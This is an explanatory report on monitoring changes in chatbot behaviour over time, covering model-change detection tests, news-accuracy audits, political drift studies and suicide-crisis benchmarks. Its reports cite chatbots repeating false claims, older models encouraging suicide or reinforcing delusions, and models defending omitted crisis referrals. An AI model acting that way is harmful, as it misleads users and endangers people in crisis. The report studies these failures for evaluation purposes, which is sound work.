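The grader's instructions also have to suit the questions. The grader in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* counts an answer that only repeats the request as a refusal. AI Watchman asks models to repeat a page, so this grader would mark a perfect response as a refusal.

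Phrase lists like AI Watchman's usually understate refusals because they miss new wordings. A changed panel can raise or lower the refusal rate, and DeepSeek's incomplete August round raised it.

A monitor can protect itself against these errors in several ways:

- **A frozen grader.** The monitor can download a grading model and keep its weights, software, instructions and settings fixed. It should also save every answer, so that if it ever has to replace the grader, the new one can relabel the whole record.
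- **Human-checked samples.** A frozen grader can still get worse as models develop new ways of refusing, so people should read a random sample of answers in every round, including ones the grader passed. If they find no missed refusals among 100 passed answers, the true share could still be 3 percent, more than GPT-5's entire measured refusal rate of 1.2 percent. Getting the limit down to 1 percent takes about 300 answers. AI Watchman could reduce this work with a program that picks out responses that differ a lot from the original page.
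- **Overlap rounds.** When a monitor changes its questions or rules, it should run the old and new versions side by side for a few rounds. For its retry rule, AI Watchman could publish one rate based on first tries alone and another that includes the second tries.
- **Matched comparisons.** If a round is incomplete, the monitor should compare only the pages that appear in both rounds.

### Did the served model change at all?

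Other tests check for any change in the model behind an API, regardless of topic. They can't show that a chatbot has become stricter about abortion, but they can help explain why it seems to have.

Gao and colleagues developed *model equality testing*, which compares two batches of answers to the same prompts. One batch comes from a reference, such as the original downloadable model or the same API a month earlier, and the other from the API today. A program lines up pairs of answers and counts the positions where they match. If answers match better within each batch than between the batches, the batches probably come from different models. The program can test whether the gap is larger than chance would produce by repeatedly shuffling the answers between the batches and recalculating the gap.

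In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model a median of 77.4 percent of the time. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 *endpoints* for four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. An endpoint is one company's version of a particular model. Eleven differed from the models Meta had released. Each audit cost less than $1. Together AI's endpoints passed every test, and the paper discloses that Liang is one of the company's founders.

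The test can perform much worse than those simulations suggest. In experiments with smaller models, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test usually caught a switch only about 5 percent of the time, no better than its false alarm rate. The same model could also look like two different models when run on different serving software.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) made such testing far cheaper by looking at probabilities instead of text. A model assigns a probability to every possible token before choosing one, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The method sends the single letter "x", requests one token, and records these log probabilities. It repeats the request to average out small fluctuations, then checks whether the averages have changed.

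The researchers made 290 altered versions of five small models and compared three methods. In the table, accuracy is the chance that a method gives an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | 0.92 | $0.14 |

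Log-probability tracking could detect even a single step of fine-tuning. But only 23 percent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many AI companies, return the probabilities this method requires.

The team ran the method every hour for more than four months on 189 endpoints. A 5 percent threshold would have produced about 438 false alarms a year at each endpoint, so the team required a jump to be at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average and to meet a minimum size. It found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models that anyone can download. When the team asked providers about some earlier suspected changes, no provider confirmed any. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of the two that declined, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

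The detector found no changes at 19 OpenAI endpoints. Chauvin and colleagues were apparently still checking GPT-4.1 every hour on September 24, 2025, when OpenAI began rejecting one-token requests for it through OpenRouter. Their record therefore probably covers the abortion spike. The lack of a detected change is evidence that OpenAI didn't retrain GPT-4.1 in early September, but it doesn't rule out a filter that reacts only to certain texts, because the letter "x" wouldn't trigger one. The detector's high threshold could also have caused it to miss a small update. In addition, AI Watchman used OpenAI's batch service, which may have behaved differently.

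*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) tests APIs that return only text with *border inputs*, prompts for which two candidates for the first token are almost equally likely. When randomness is set to its minimum, a model nearly always starts its answer with the most likely token, so a small change to the model usually has no visible effect. On a border input, tiny fluctuations decide between the two tokens, so both keep appearing when the prompt is repeated. Even a slight change to the model can break the tie, so that one of the tokens stops appearing.

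The method finds border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one first token. It then samples each of these 50 times to measure how often each first token normally appears. Each later check sends five of the prompts three times. When two first tokens are equally likely, three samples miss one of them a quarter of the time, so the method averages over the prompts. In tests on altered models it reached an accuracy of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. Model equality testing reached 0.61 at the same price.

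Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 78 percent of 131 commercial endpoints. They also checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight changes that lasted at least four days. One matched Together AI's public changelog, which showed that the company began sending requests for one Mistral model to a larger one on January 29. The method therefore detected one confirmed change on a real service, but the study covered only cheap endpoints. The method also failed on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the first token was not visible.

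### A detected change may not matter

The more sensitive these tests are, the more harmless changes they find, such as a single step of fine-tuning that no user would notice. In one of the 37 suspected changes, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial software edit. Log-probability tracking also can't distinguish a model update from a change in hardware or serving software.

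Gao and colleagues checked whether versions of a model with a larger measured distance between them also differed more in programming accuracy. Distance accounted for only about 39 percent of the variation in the accuracy gap. Some versions were far apart but equally inaccurate because they failed in different ways.

A test can also miss large changes in the answers people read. A test of the API wouldn't detect a new system prompt in the chatbot app, and a test that uses the letter "x" doesn't show how a search tool chooses its sources on abortion.

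A monitor can run a cheap test on the API every hour and, when the test detects a change, run an extra round of the full question panel. Chauvin and colleagues suggest this kind of arrangement. The panel should also run on its normal schedule, since the hourly test will miss some changes.

In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) propose reading the extra round by calculating the share of requests whose outcome changed, for example from an answer to a refusal. They stress that a changed outcome is only a reason to inspect the request, not a failure in itself, because an update can improve outcomes. Like AI Watchman's refusal counts, the measure misses changes in an answer's accuracy, which the monitor has to check separately.

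## Are chatbots' answers on news and politics getting better or worse?

By August 2025, chatbots were giving more correct answers and more false ones about the news than a year earlier, because they had stopped declining to answer. On politics, models from the largest developers seem to have moved slightly to the right, though part of that shift may be more cautious wording. Only a few groups have run the same test more than once, and they usually changed something between rounds.

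### NewsGuard's test of false claims

The best-known news test comes from NewsGuard, a New York company that rates the reliability of news sources. For each round, its analysts pick ten false claims spreading online and put each one to ten or eleven chatbots in three ways. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes these as a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a request from someone who wants to spread it. The analysts then record whether each chatbot repeated the claim, debunked it or gave no answer.

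NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2025 with August 2024. Talbot and Olson's *AI False Claims Monitor* (2025) and NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) report two other rounds from the same summer that help judge that comparison. The last column of the table excludes prompts that got no answer.

| Round | Repeated the claim | No answer | Debunked it | False share of answers given |
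|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

The rate of false claims rose by 15 points between July and August 2025, almost as much as over the whole year. If NewsGuard had published its anniversary comparison a month earlier, it would have reported a rise from 18 to 20 percent.

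August's 15-point jump may have come from harder claims. NewsGuard picks new claims each round, and a claim that fools one chatbot will often fool others, so a round is closer to a sample of ten claims than of 300 answers. If the answers, at least 300 per round, were independent, chance would almost never produce a jump that large. AI Watchman avoids this problem by freezing its Wikipedia pages, which a test of current news can't do. NewsGuard could repeat a few claims from the previous round, although old claims probably get easier as fact-checkers write about them.

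The results for single chatbots are even less certain. Until August 2025, NewsGuard published only averages, in which a little-used chatbot such as Inflection's Pi counts as much as ChatGPT. It then named the chatbots, and Axios reported that Gemini's rate of false answers had risen from 7 to 17 percent in a year, while Claude's was unchanged. Each chatbot gave 30 answers, so Gemini's rise amounts to three more false ones.

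NewsGuard now runs the test every quarter. In January 2026, eleven chatbots repeated false claims more than 28 percent of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). That rate is lower than in August 2025 but about the same as in June 2025, so it is weak evidence of improvement. NewsGuard ran another round in May, but the public page for it gives no overall rate, and readers must provide contact details to get the report.

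NewsGuard also sells data to technology companies to help "fine-tune and provide guardrails for" AI models, according to its press release for the August round, NewsGuard (2025). A high error rate helps advertise this product, and NewsGuard chooses the claims, writes the fact-checks and grades the answers. That doesn't make its figures wrong, and Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found a similar range of failure rates when he tested some of the same models on similar claims, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

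### Refusing less, or searching a worse web?

According to NewsGuard, the rise between the two Augusts happened because chatbots stopped declining to answer questions about the news and began searching a web that contains a lot of propaganda.

Based on the table, the end of refusals accounts for roughly 8 of the 17 points, and a higher error rate among the answers accounts for the other 9. In August 2024, the chatbots answered 69 percent of the prompts, and 26 percent of those answers repeated the false claim. If they had answered every prompt and been wrong just as often, the overall rate would have been 26 percent instead of 18. The prompts they declined were probably harder than average, because many would have been about events after the models' training. If so, the end of refusals accounts for more than half of the rise.

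The same change also produced more correct answers, with debunks rising from 51 to 65 percent. The NewsGuard press release includes a "broader fail rate" that counts refusals as failures, and this fell from 49 to 35 percent. The same two rounds could therefore be reported as errors nearly doubling or as failures falling by more than a quarter. The better summary depends on what people do after a refusal. A refusal is better than a false answer for someone who then reads a reliable news site, but it may not be for someone who turns to social media. A monitor should publish the shares of debunks, refusals and false answers, as NewsGuard did for June and July.

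The remaining 9 points could come from search, from harder claims or from both. Search could make answers worse if a chatbot finds a fabricated report and treats it as news. For example, NewsGuard asked chatbots whether the Moldovan parliament's leader, Igor Grosu, had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". Euronews (2025) traces the claim to a fabricated report that imitated a Romanian news outlet and used AI-generated audio of Grosu's voice. Some of the chatbots cited material from Russian influence operations that create fake news sites.

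But search also lets a chatbot check claims. In mid-July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods, and the chatbots debunked about three quarters of them. They left falsehoods unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a falsehood than when it succeeded. Those sources may have misled it, but perhaps few good sources existed on those claims. In Wack's research, AI tools made more errors when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

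The NPR test was separate from NewsGuard's series, and its result doesn't show an improvement on the 65 percent of August 2025. NPR tested fewer chatbots and left out requests from people trying to spread a claim, which are probably the hardest to handle well. The test would also be difficult to repeat, because after NPR shared the failed questions with Microsoft, the company's search engine stopped generating AI summaries for them. A second round with the same questions would partly measure that fix.

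A monitor could measure the effect of search directly by asking the same questions on the same day with search on and off, as Cen and colleagues did during the 2024 campaign.

### The BBC's two rounds

In the BBC's tests, chatbots' answers improved while refusals fell. In the first round, published in February 2025, BBC journalists found a significant issue in 51 percent of answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

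For the second round, the BBC joined the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 shared questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of the same four assistants (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025). Each question included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists rated the answers on accuracy, sourcing and context, and on whether the answers separated opinion from fact and avoided attributing opinions to the broadcaster.

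The second study found a significant issue in 45 percent of 2,709 answers. This isn't directly comparable with the 51 percent in the BBC's first round, because the 45 percent includes results from 21 other broadcasters. In the BBC's own results, the share fell from 51 to 37 percent. Refusals went from 3 percent in the BBC's first round to 0.5 percent across the whole second study. They were too rare in both to explain much of the improvement.

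Gemini raised the overall rate of significant issues considerably. It had them in 76 percent of its answers, mostly because its sources were missing or didn't support what it said, compared with 30 to 37 percent for the other three assistants. Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 34 percent. If Google had fixed only Gemini's citations, the overall rate would have fallen a great deal even though no assistant had become better at getting facts right.

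The BBC's 14-point improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The BBC had at most 120 answers to the 30 shared questions, so the second figure alone has a margin of error of about nine points either way. The project team had also adapted the questions. The choice of questions matters a lot, because assistants struggled with stories that were still developing. Journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 48 percent of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" but in only 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A round of testing in a busy news month could therefore produce worse results even if no model had changed.

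After the second round, EBU (2025) was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but a third round has apparently not appeared. In July 2026, the EBU called for AI companies to be more accountable. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still relied on the 2025 figures, which came from answers that were by then more than a year old. Like NewsGuard, the broadcasters have an interest in the result, because they compete with AI assistants for audiences and the EBU asks in its report for more control over how assistants use their work.

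### Have models moved to the right?

*Changing Tunes* (Nogueira et al., 2026) tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks, using 200 questions based on real regulatory changes in 12 political areas. The models generally stayed neutral, but their answers moved slightly to the right over time. The shift was larger for some topics and models, and it often coincided with the release of a new version. The models also became less certain and hedged more.

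Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, covered a longer period by comparing four generations of OpenAI's models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. They developed a reusable framework in which researchers specify each model by its dated name, give it political statements with several different prompts, and test whether the differences between versions are larger than chance would produce. In 4,000 answers, the newer models appeared less left-leaning than the older ones, though they still tended to imitate progressive personalities.

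The study fixed the versions it tested, so it leaves out changes to the chatbot app. Questionnaires also have weaknesses, which *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) reviews. Models can take different positions when they answer freely instead of picking an option, and their positions on abstract statements don't predict how they would vote in real referendums. The questions in *Changing Tunes* are closer to what people might ask. The shift is more believable because the two studies agree on its direction despite using such different methods.

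The increase in hedging can look like a political shift. Suppose a monitor scores answers from −10 (left) to +10 (right), and a model averages −2. If half of the model's positions become "experts disagree", which scores zero, its average could move to about −1. The monitor would record a shift to the right even though the model had not taken any more conservative positions. Hedging could explain some of the drift that Nogueira and colleagues found.

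Something similar happened to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in September 2026, while Vasilyev was testing it. Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations, twice a day for 30 days, to score 40 actions by the last four US administrations from −5 (very harmful) to +5 (very beneficial). The average scores across all five were +2.65 for Obama's actions, +2.04 for Biden's, −0.67 for those of Trump's first term and −2.95 for those of his second.

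On five days between September 15 and 21, Opus 5 became more hesitant about all four administrations. Its scores moved toward zero, its confidence fell, and words such as "uncertain" and "contested" became about twice as common in its comments. Because it rated Democratic presidents less favourably and Trump less unfavourably than usual, the change would look like a week-long move to the right on a left-right scale. Opus 5's scores returned to their usual level on September 22, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Vasilyev found no documented change that would explain the episode.

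A monitor can guard against this mistake by reporting both the share of answers that take a position and the average slant of those answers.

### Neutral compared with what?

All five chatbots in Vasilyev's study rated both Democratic presidents above zero and both Trump terms below zero. This could reflect political bias or an accurate judgment of the policies, and it's impossible to tell which from the scores. Agreement among the chatbots doesn't resolve this, because models trained on similar data may share the same errors.

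To call an answer slanted, a monitor needs a neutral baseline to compare it with. That baseline could be average public opinion, though it is unclear whether this should mean opinion among Americans, the chatbot's users or people worldwide. It could also be the midpoint between the main parties, which shifts whenever a party changes its positions, or the best available evidence.

The same answer can be neutral by one of these standards and slanted by another. Suppose a chatbot says that a new tariff will raise consumer prices. That answer is neutral by the standard of evidence if most economists agree, but slanted by the standard of the party midpoint if one party supports the tariff and denies that prices will rise. This is the trade-off between neutrality and accuracy that Metaxa and Engler describe.

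The developers' own tests also use different standards, with Anthropic testing for even-handedness and OpenAI for objectivity. Under OpenAI's published rules for its models, which NPR quotes, the assistant should emphasize "positions with the strongest scientific support". On the tariff question, a model could do well by OpenAI's standard and badly by a strict reading of Anthropic's. The two companies' scores therefore can't be compared directly, and a good score on either test doesn't contradict the drift reported in *Changing Tunes*. The tests are more useful for comparing a new model with the one it replaces, as long as the company keeps the questions and the grader the same.

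An outside monitor can likewise measure change without an agreed neutral point. If a model's average answer on immigration moves by half a point in a week, people who disagree about where the average should be can still agree that it moved.

A monitor can also measure whether a chatbot treats *mirrored questions* equally. It could ask for the best case for stricter gun laws, then for looser ones, and compare how often the chatbot refuses, how long the answers are and how many caveats they contain. Anthropic's public test uses pairs like this, so outsiders could run it every week. Comparing paired answers also cancels out some irrelevant changes. If an update makes a chatbot wordier on every subject, both answers get longer and the gap between them stays about the same.

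Comparing paired requests works best when the two sides disagree about values. When they disagree about facts, unequal treatment can be right. For example, a chatbot that readily argues that the 2020 election was fair should still add caveats to an argument that it was stolen. The requests in each pair also have to differ in only one respect. Vasilyev didn't test whether naming the administration affected an action's score. A monitor could test this by describing the same action twice, once as Obama's and once as Trump's.

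### What was tested before the 2026 midterms

Several groups tested chatbots before the US midterm elections on November 3, 2026, and found very different error rates. In early 2026, States United Democracy Center found no factual errors in answers to voters' questions. In May, the company Forum AI found at least one error in nearly 36 percent of four chatbots' answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). In June, de la Fuente and colleagues judged 12 percent of English answers outdated or inaccurate, and another 16 percent incomplete or unclear.

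The groups got different results because they asked different questions, tested different models and counted different things as errors, not because chatbots got much worse in the spring and then recovered by summer. De la Fuente and colleagues deliberately chose ten states where rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so their error rate is probably higher than the national average. They also found that 71 percent of answers were accurate and complete in English, compared with 55 percent in Spanish. The models did much better on leading questions that contained false claims about election fraud, and none of them affirmed the claims more than 4 percent of the time.

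Only States United repeated its test. In September and October 2025, 6.9 percent of Google's answers (15 answers) and 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's (23 answers) contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, none did. Google's switch to lists of links during the second round explains part of its improvement, since a list of links can't state a wrong deadline, but it doesn't explain ChatGPT's. However, the second round covered only three of the original six states, so a fair comparison would use the same three states in both rounds.

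An answer without errors could still be of little use. In the second round, ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9 percent of its answers about who was running for governor. It mentioned the state's official election website in 39.4 percent of its answers, while Google mentioned the site in 55.6 percent of its written summaries and in none of its lists of links.

Vasilyev's study was the only one of these tests to run every day, from September 13 to October 12, and it used the consumer chatbots instead of an API. The chatbots were mostly steady. For most configurations, waiting 25 days changed the scores less than switching to another company's chatbot did. Two different configurations disagreed on whether an action was good or bad in only about 4 percent of same-day comparisons.

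Besides the week when Opus 5 became hesitant, Vasilyev found two other changes in the services. On six days in September, Claude Sonnet 5 gave August 2026 as the date its knowledge ended, instead of the usual January. On those days its comments were about 16 percent longer, and it called twice as many presidential actions neutral. For one day in the middle of that period, both the date and the length of its comments returned to normal. This suggests that Anthropic was sometimes serving a different model or configuration under the same name. A user could have noticed only by asking the chatbot about itself.

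The other change came on September 27, when Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its chatbot. The chatbot's comments on the presidential actions became almost three times as long, average confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5, and the scores became milder and closer to those of the other chatbots. Mistral had announced that it was moving accounts in phases but didn't say which model the new version used. On the first day, the main sign of the change in the app was that "incognito mode" was now called "Temporary chat".

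The study is a limited test of political answers because three of the five configurations were Claude models, Claude Opus 5 helped choose the presidential actions, and people rarely ask a chatbot to score 40 policies at once. The study also ended three weeks before the vote. All of these tests had finished before OpenAI announced ChatGPT's live voting data, so none measured whether the data improved the answers.

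## What is measured about suicide and self-harm, and by whom?

Outsiders can test how a chatbot answers a simulated person in crisis, but only the developer can see how often real people in crisis write to it and how it answers them. The outside tests have become much more detailed since 2025, while OpenAI's best-known figure for real users is more than a year old.

### A test written by clinicians

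*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), a TIME article of October 9, 2026, covered new research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer people to help. The research was very probably *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data and tests. *DistressBench* tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations in English.

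Licensed clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of every conversation. The user sends one message in 299 of them and three in nearly all the others. Each conversation has its own list of 6 to 20 yes-or-no criteria for a good final reply, such as whether it names the right crisis service for the situation. An AI model drafted most of the lists, but the clinicians reworded 88.5 percent of its criteria and added 1,731 of their own. They also gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 20.

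The score is the share of the total weight that a reply earns:

score = Σ *wᵢℓᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

Here *wᵢ* is the weight of a criterion, and *ℓᵢ* is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not. Suppose three criteria have weights of 20, 15 and 5. A reply that meets the first and the last earns 25 points out of 40, or 62.5 percent. Three AI models judge whether the reply meets each criterion, and the majority decides.

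Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest, at 88.4 percent. The median model scored 71.4 percent, and the lowest, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 41.2 percent. The clinicians' own reference answers scored 98.7 percent, but the clinicians could see the criteria while writing, so their score doesn't show how well a human counselor would do.

The models did best at avoiding harmful content. The median model met 94.5 percent of the criteria for this, but only 70.3 percent of those for pointing to specific help and 46.0 percent of those for calming the situation. Counting refusals, as AI Watchman does, doesn't measure this difference. A test that rewards refusal would also count empty replies as successes. One model returned an empty reply in 7.5 percent of conversations, mostly when the user was becoming agitated and hardly ever when the user was planning suicide.

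The ranking is less reliable than the general pattern. Longer replies have more chances to meet a criterion, and Muse Spark 1.2's median reply was 747 words, against 320 across all models. A simple adjustment for length moved it from first place to seventh, though naming a helpline or making a safety plan also makes a reply longer. Also, Meta has owned 49 percent of Scale AI since 2025.

### What the 35 percent figure means

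The paper's headline result is that models missed at least one criterion about pointing to help in 35.3 percent of the conversations where they fully recognized the crisis. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations and found that the model still named a crisis line or emergency service in 77 percent. The final reply offered no route to human help in 18 percent, and none of the model's replies did in 5.5 percent.

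A model that recognized the crisis offered no route to help at all in about 2 percent of conversations (5.5 percent of 35.3 percent), and none in its final reply in about 6 percent. "Frequently fail to refer" is too strong a description of these rates. But the rates leave out the conversations where the model did not fully recognize the crisis, roughly a third of the total, and help may have been missing more often there.

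People can also disagree about whether every miss was a mistake. The researchers gave models their own reply alongside one that met the missing criterion, and the models usually chose their own. When the criterion was about pointing to help, the models explicitly defended the omission in 39 percent of cases. Chatbots can also overdo referrals. In Fortune (2025), the researcher Ateev Mehrotra complains that chatbots mostly hand the problem back to the person by telling them to call a hotline.

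### Do newer models do better?

Mehrotra was discussing a simpler test from August 2025, in which researchers asked chatbots single questions graded by how much risk they carried. The chatbots answered questions of intermediate risk inconsistently. ChatGPT also kept giving an outdated hotline number instead of 988, the current US crisis line, according to PsyPost. Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026) describes another study from that month, which covered 29 chatbots, 24 of them intended for mental health care. Moen's *what AI chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (2026) reports that none met the study's full standard for responding to a crisis.

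Comparing these results with DistressBench's doesn't show how much chatbots have improved, because the questions and scoring are different. The best outside evidence comes from Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that ran the same test on old and new models. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic, and measured 14 behaviours, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). The test covered 77 model versions, according to Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots*.

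The newer models were far less likely to encourage suicide openly or to reinforce delusions. Most were still too willing to help with tasks such as farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent. Transluce also found more replies that urged the user to seek support while supplying the harmful material, and a test that only checks for a helpline would pass those replies.

OpenAI and Anthropic helped make the simulated users realistic by scanning real chats and sending Transluce anonymized patterns, but not the conversations themselves. This is a sensible way to combine the companies' data with Transluce's simulations, although Transluce had to trust the companies' account of how people in crisis write.

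Transluce compared versions within one study, so its results can't show whether a company loosened a filter in July and tightened it again in August. No outside group appears to have published results from the same suicide test at regular intervals. That could change soon, because Transluce plans to release its tools by the end of 2026, and Scale AI offers to score new models on request.

### What a repeated test would need

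DistressBench already has two of the features needed for repeated measurement. First, it is precise. With 718 conversations run three times each, the margin of error for the leading model is about 0.9 points either way, so a second round should be able to detect a fall of two points. Second, Scale AI is releasing only 359 of the conversations and keeping the other 359 private, so a model trained on the public half should score higher on that half than on the private one. This protection is incomplete because a developer can see any question sent to its servers.

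Three-message conversations are too short, though. In results Anthropic published in December 2025, its older Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2 percent of single messages with clear risk, and the newer Opus 4.5 to 98.6 percent. In longer conversations, the older model responded appropriately 56 percent of the time and the newer one 86 percent. A monitor that sent only single messages would have missed nearly all of this improvement, and would presumably miss a similar decline.

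Outside tests have found similar results. The company Mpathic tested six models on 300 role plays designed by 50 clinicians, each 10 to 15 turns long. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when warning signs were subtle or built up slowly, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Separately, Rein and colleagues recorded at least one violation in 18 of 20 conversations, each about 40 exchanges long. But the testers were trying to cause violations, and they used only one model.

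Long conversations are harder to repeat exactly. DistressBench's user messages are fixed, so the simulated person says the same thing in every round, even if the chatbot has just asked a question. A simulated user that reacts is more realistic, but it is usually an AI model too, so the monitor has to keep both that model and the grader unchanged and run each scenario many times. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* describes SIM-VAIL, a framework that tested nine chatbots with 30 user profiles in 810 conversations. Each chatbot had three conversations per profile, which is enough for an overall picture but too few to track how one chatbot treats one kind of user.

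The test needs separate accounts for teenagers. In DistressBench, the models scored almost the same with users under 18 (70.7 percent) as with adults (71.0 percent), but the researchers tested models, not the products teenagers use, which can have extra protections such as alerts to parents. Those protections can fail independently of the model, and *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers one such failure.

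In March 2026, the child safety group Common Sense Media tested Claude with accounts representing users aged 13 to 17, although Anthropic doesn't allow users under 18. It tested the app and the website, with memory and web search switched on and off. Claude offered crisis resources and held firm when testers pushed back, according to Common Sense Media (2026). In October, the group called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after it failed in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). The two reviews covered different products, so they don't form a series yet.

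Agreeing on a score may be the hardest part. People who monitor newspapers can compare an article with published guidelines on reporting suicide, but clinicians often disagree about a chatbot's reply. Researchers measure agreement between raters with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The clinicians who checked DistressBench reached 0.64 when they judged the final reply against the written criteria. When they tried to label which turn of a conversation had gone wrong, their agreement on a similar measure was about 0.03, and the researchers withdrew that part of the study. Narrow written criteria therefore seem necessary, even if they leave out some of what makes a reply good.

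### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.05 percent of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

The same post describes an update to GPT-5. On a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated grader found that 91 percent of the updated model's answers met OpenAI's standard, up from 77 percent for the previous version, a difference too large to be chance. OpenAI estimated that answers falling short of its standard had become 65 percent less common in real conversations. Clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on 630 responses and found that the new model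 gave 52 percent fewer undesired ones.

All the comparisons favour the new model, but the size of the improvement depends on OpenAI's choices. OpenAI picked test conversations that were likely to produce bad answers. If it picked them partly because the previous model had failed on them, almost any different model would have looked better. OpenAI also wrote the standard, and its clinicians agreed with one another on only 71 to 77 percent of responses, so a different group could easily have produced a different score.

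In May 2026, OpenAI reported that safe responses had improved by 50 percent in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39 percent when the signs were spread across several chats (OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026)). The post doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50 percent improvement could mean a rise from 20 to 30 percent or from 60 to 90 percent.

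The May post also describes *safety summaries*, short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later chats. They may well help people, but like user memory, they make outside monitoring harder because a test that starts every conversation with no history won't trigger them.

The May post has no new figure for the share of users. In August 2026, Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) was still using the 0.15 percent figure from the previous autumn. That share of the 900 million weekly users reported in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) is 1.35 million people a week. This estimate is a reasonable guide to the scale, but it assumes the share stayed the same while the number of users, the model and perhaps the users themselves changed.

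Anthropic reported how well its models respond but not how many users show signs of suicidal planning. Besides the tests above, it had its models pick up partway through real conversations that older versions of Claude had sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for Opus 4.1. These conversations aren't a random sample, because users had shared them through the feedback button. Anthropic ran its tests without Claude's system prompt, which makes models easier to compare, but the scores don't describe the product people use.

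Claude.ai also has a *classifier*, a small AI model that scans chats and shows a banner with helplines when it detects possible risk. Tests run through the API don't cover this banner, which can fail even when the model's answer is good. Moen cites a test in which a consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 scenarios involving suicidal thoughts.

### Why a rare event is hard to count

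A company can't have clinicians read hundreds of millions of chats, so it uses a classifier to pick out the ones that may involve suicide. Every classifier flags some people who are not at risk and misses some who are. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to miss fewer people.

Suppose that 1,500 of a million users are at risk, which matches OpenAI's estimate of 0.15 percent. A classifier finds 1,200 of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other users, or about 1,000 people. It therefore flags about 2,200 people, or 0.22 percent of users, and almost half of them are not at risk. If an update to the classifier raises the false alarms to two in a thousand, the total becomes about 3,200, or 0.32 percent. The measured share rises by almost half even though the users have not changed.

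Clinicians can correct for false alarms fairly easily by reading a few hundred flagged chats and working out what fraction are real. Correcting for missed cases is much harder. In this example, 300 people at risk are among the about 997,800 whom the classifier passed, so a reviewer would have to read the chats of some 3,300 people, on average, to find one. Without that work, the company has to guess how many cases it misses. The true share of users at risk is 0.15 percent if the 1,200 it found are 80 percent of the total, and 0.20 percent if they are 60 percent. Among 900 million users, the difference is 450,000 people.

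The trend can be even less reliable than the estimate, because companies keep adjusting their classifiers. If the share rose from 0.15 to 0.20 percent, more users could be in danger, or the classifier could have become better at finding them. OpenAI warns that future figures may not be comparable with past ones. Using both the old and new classifiers in some rounds of measurement would reduce this problem.

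### What OpenAI's monitoring missed

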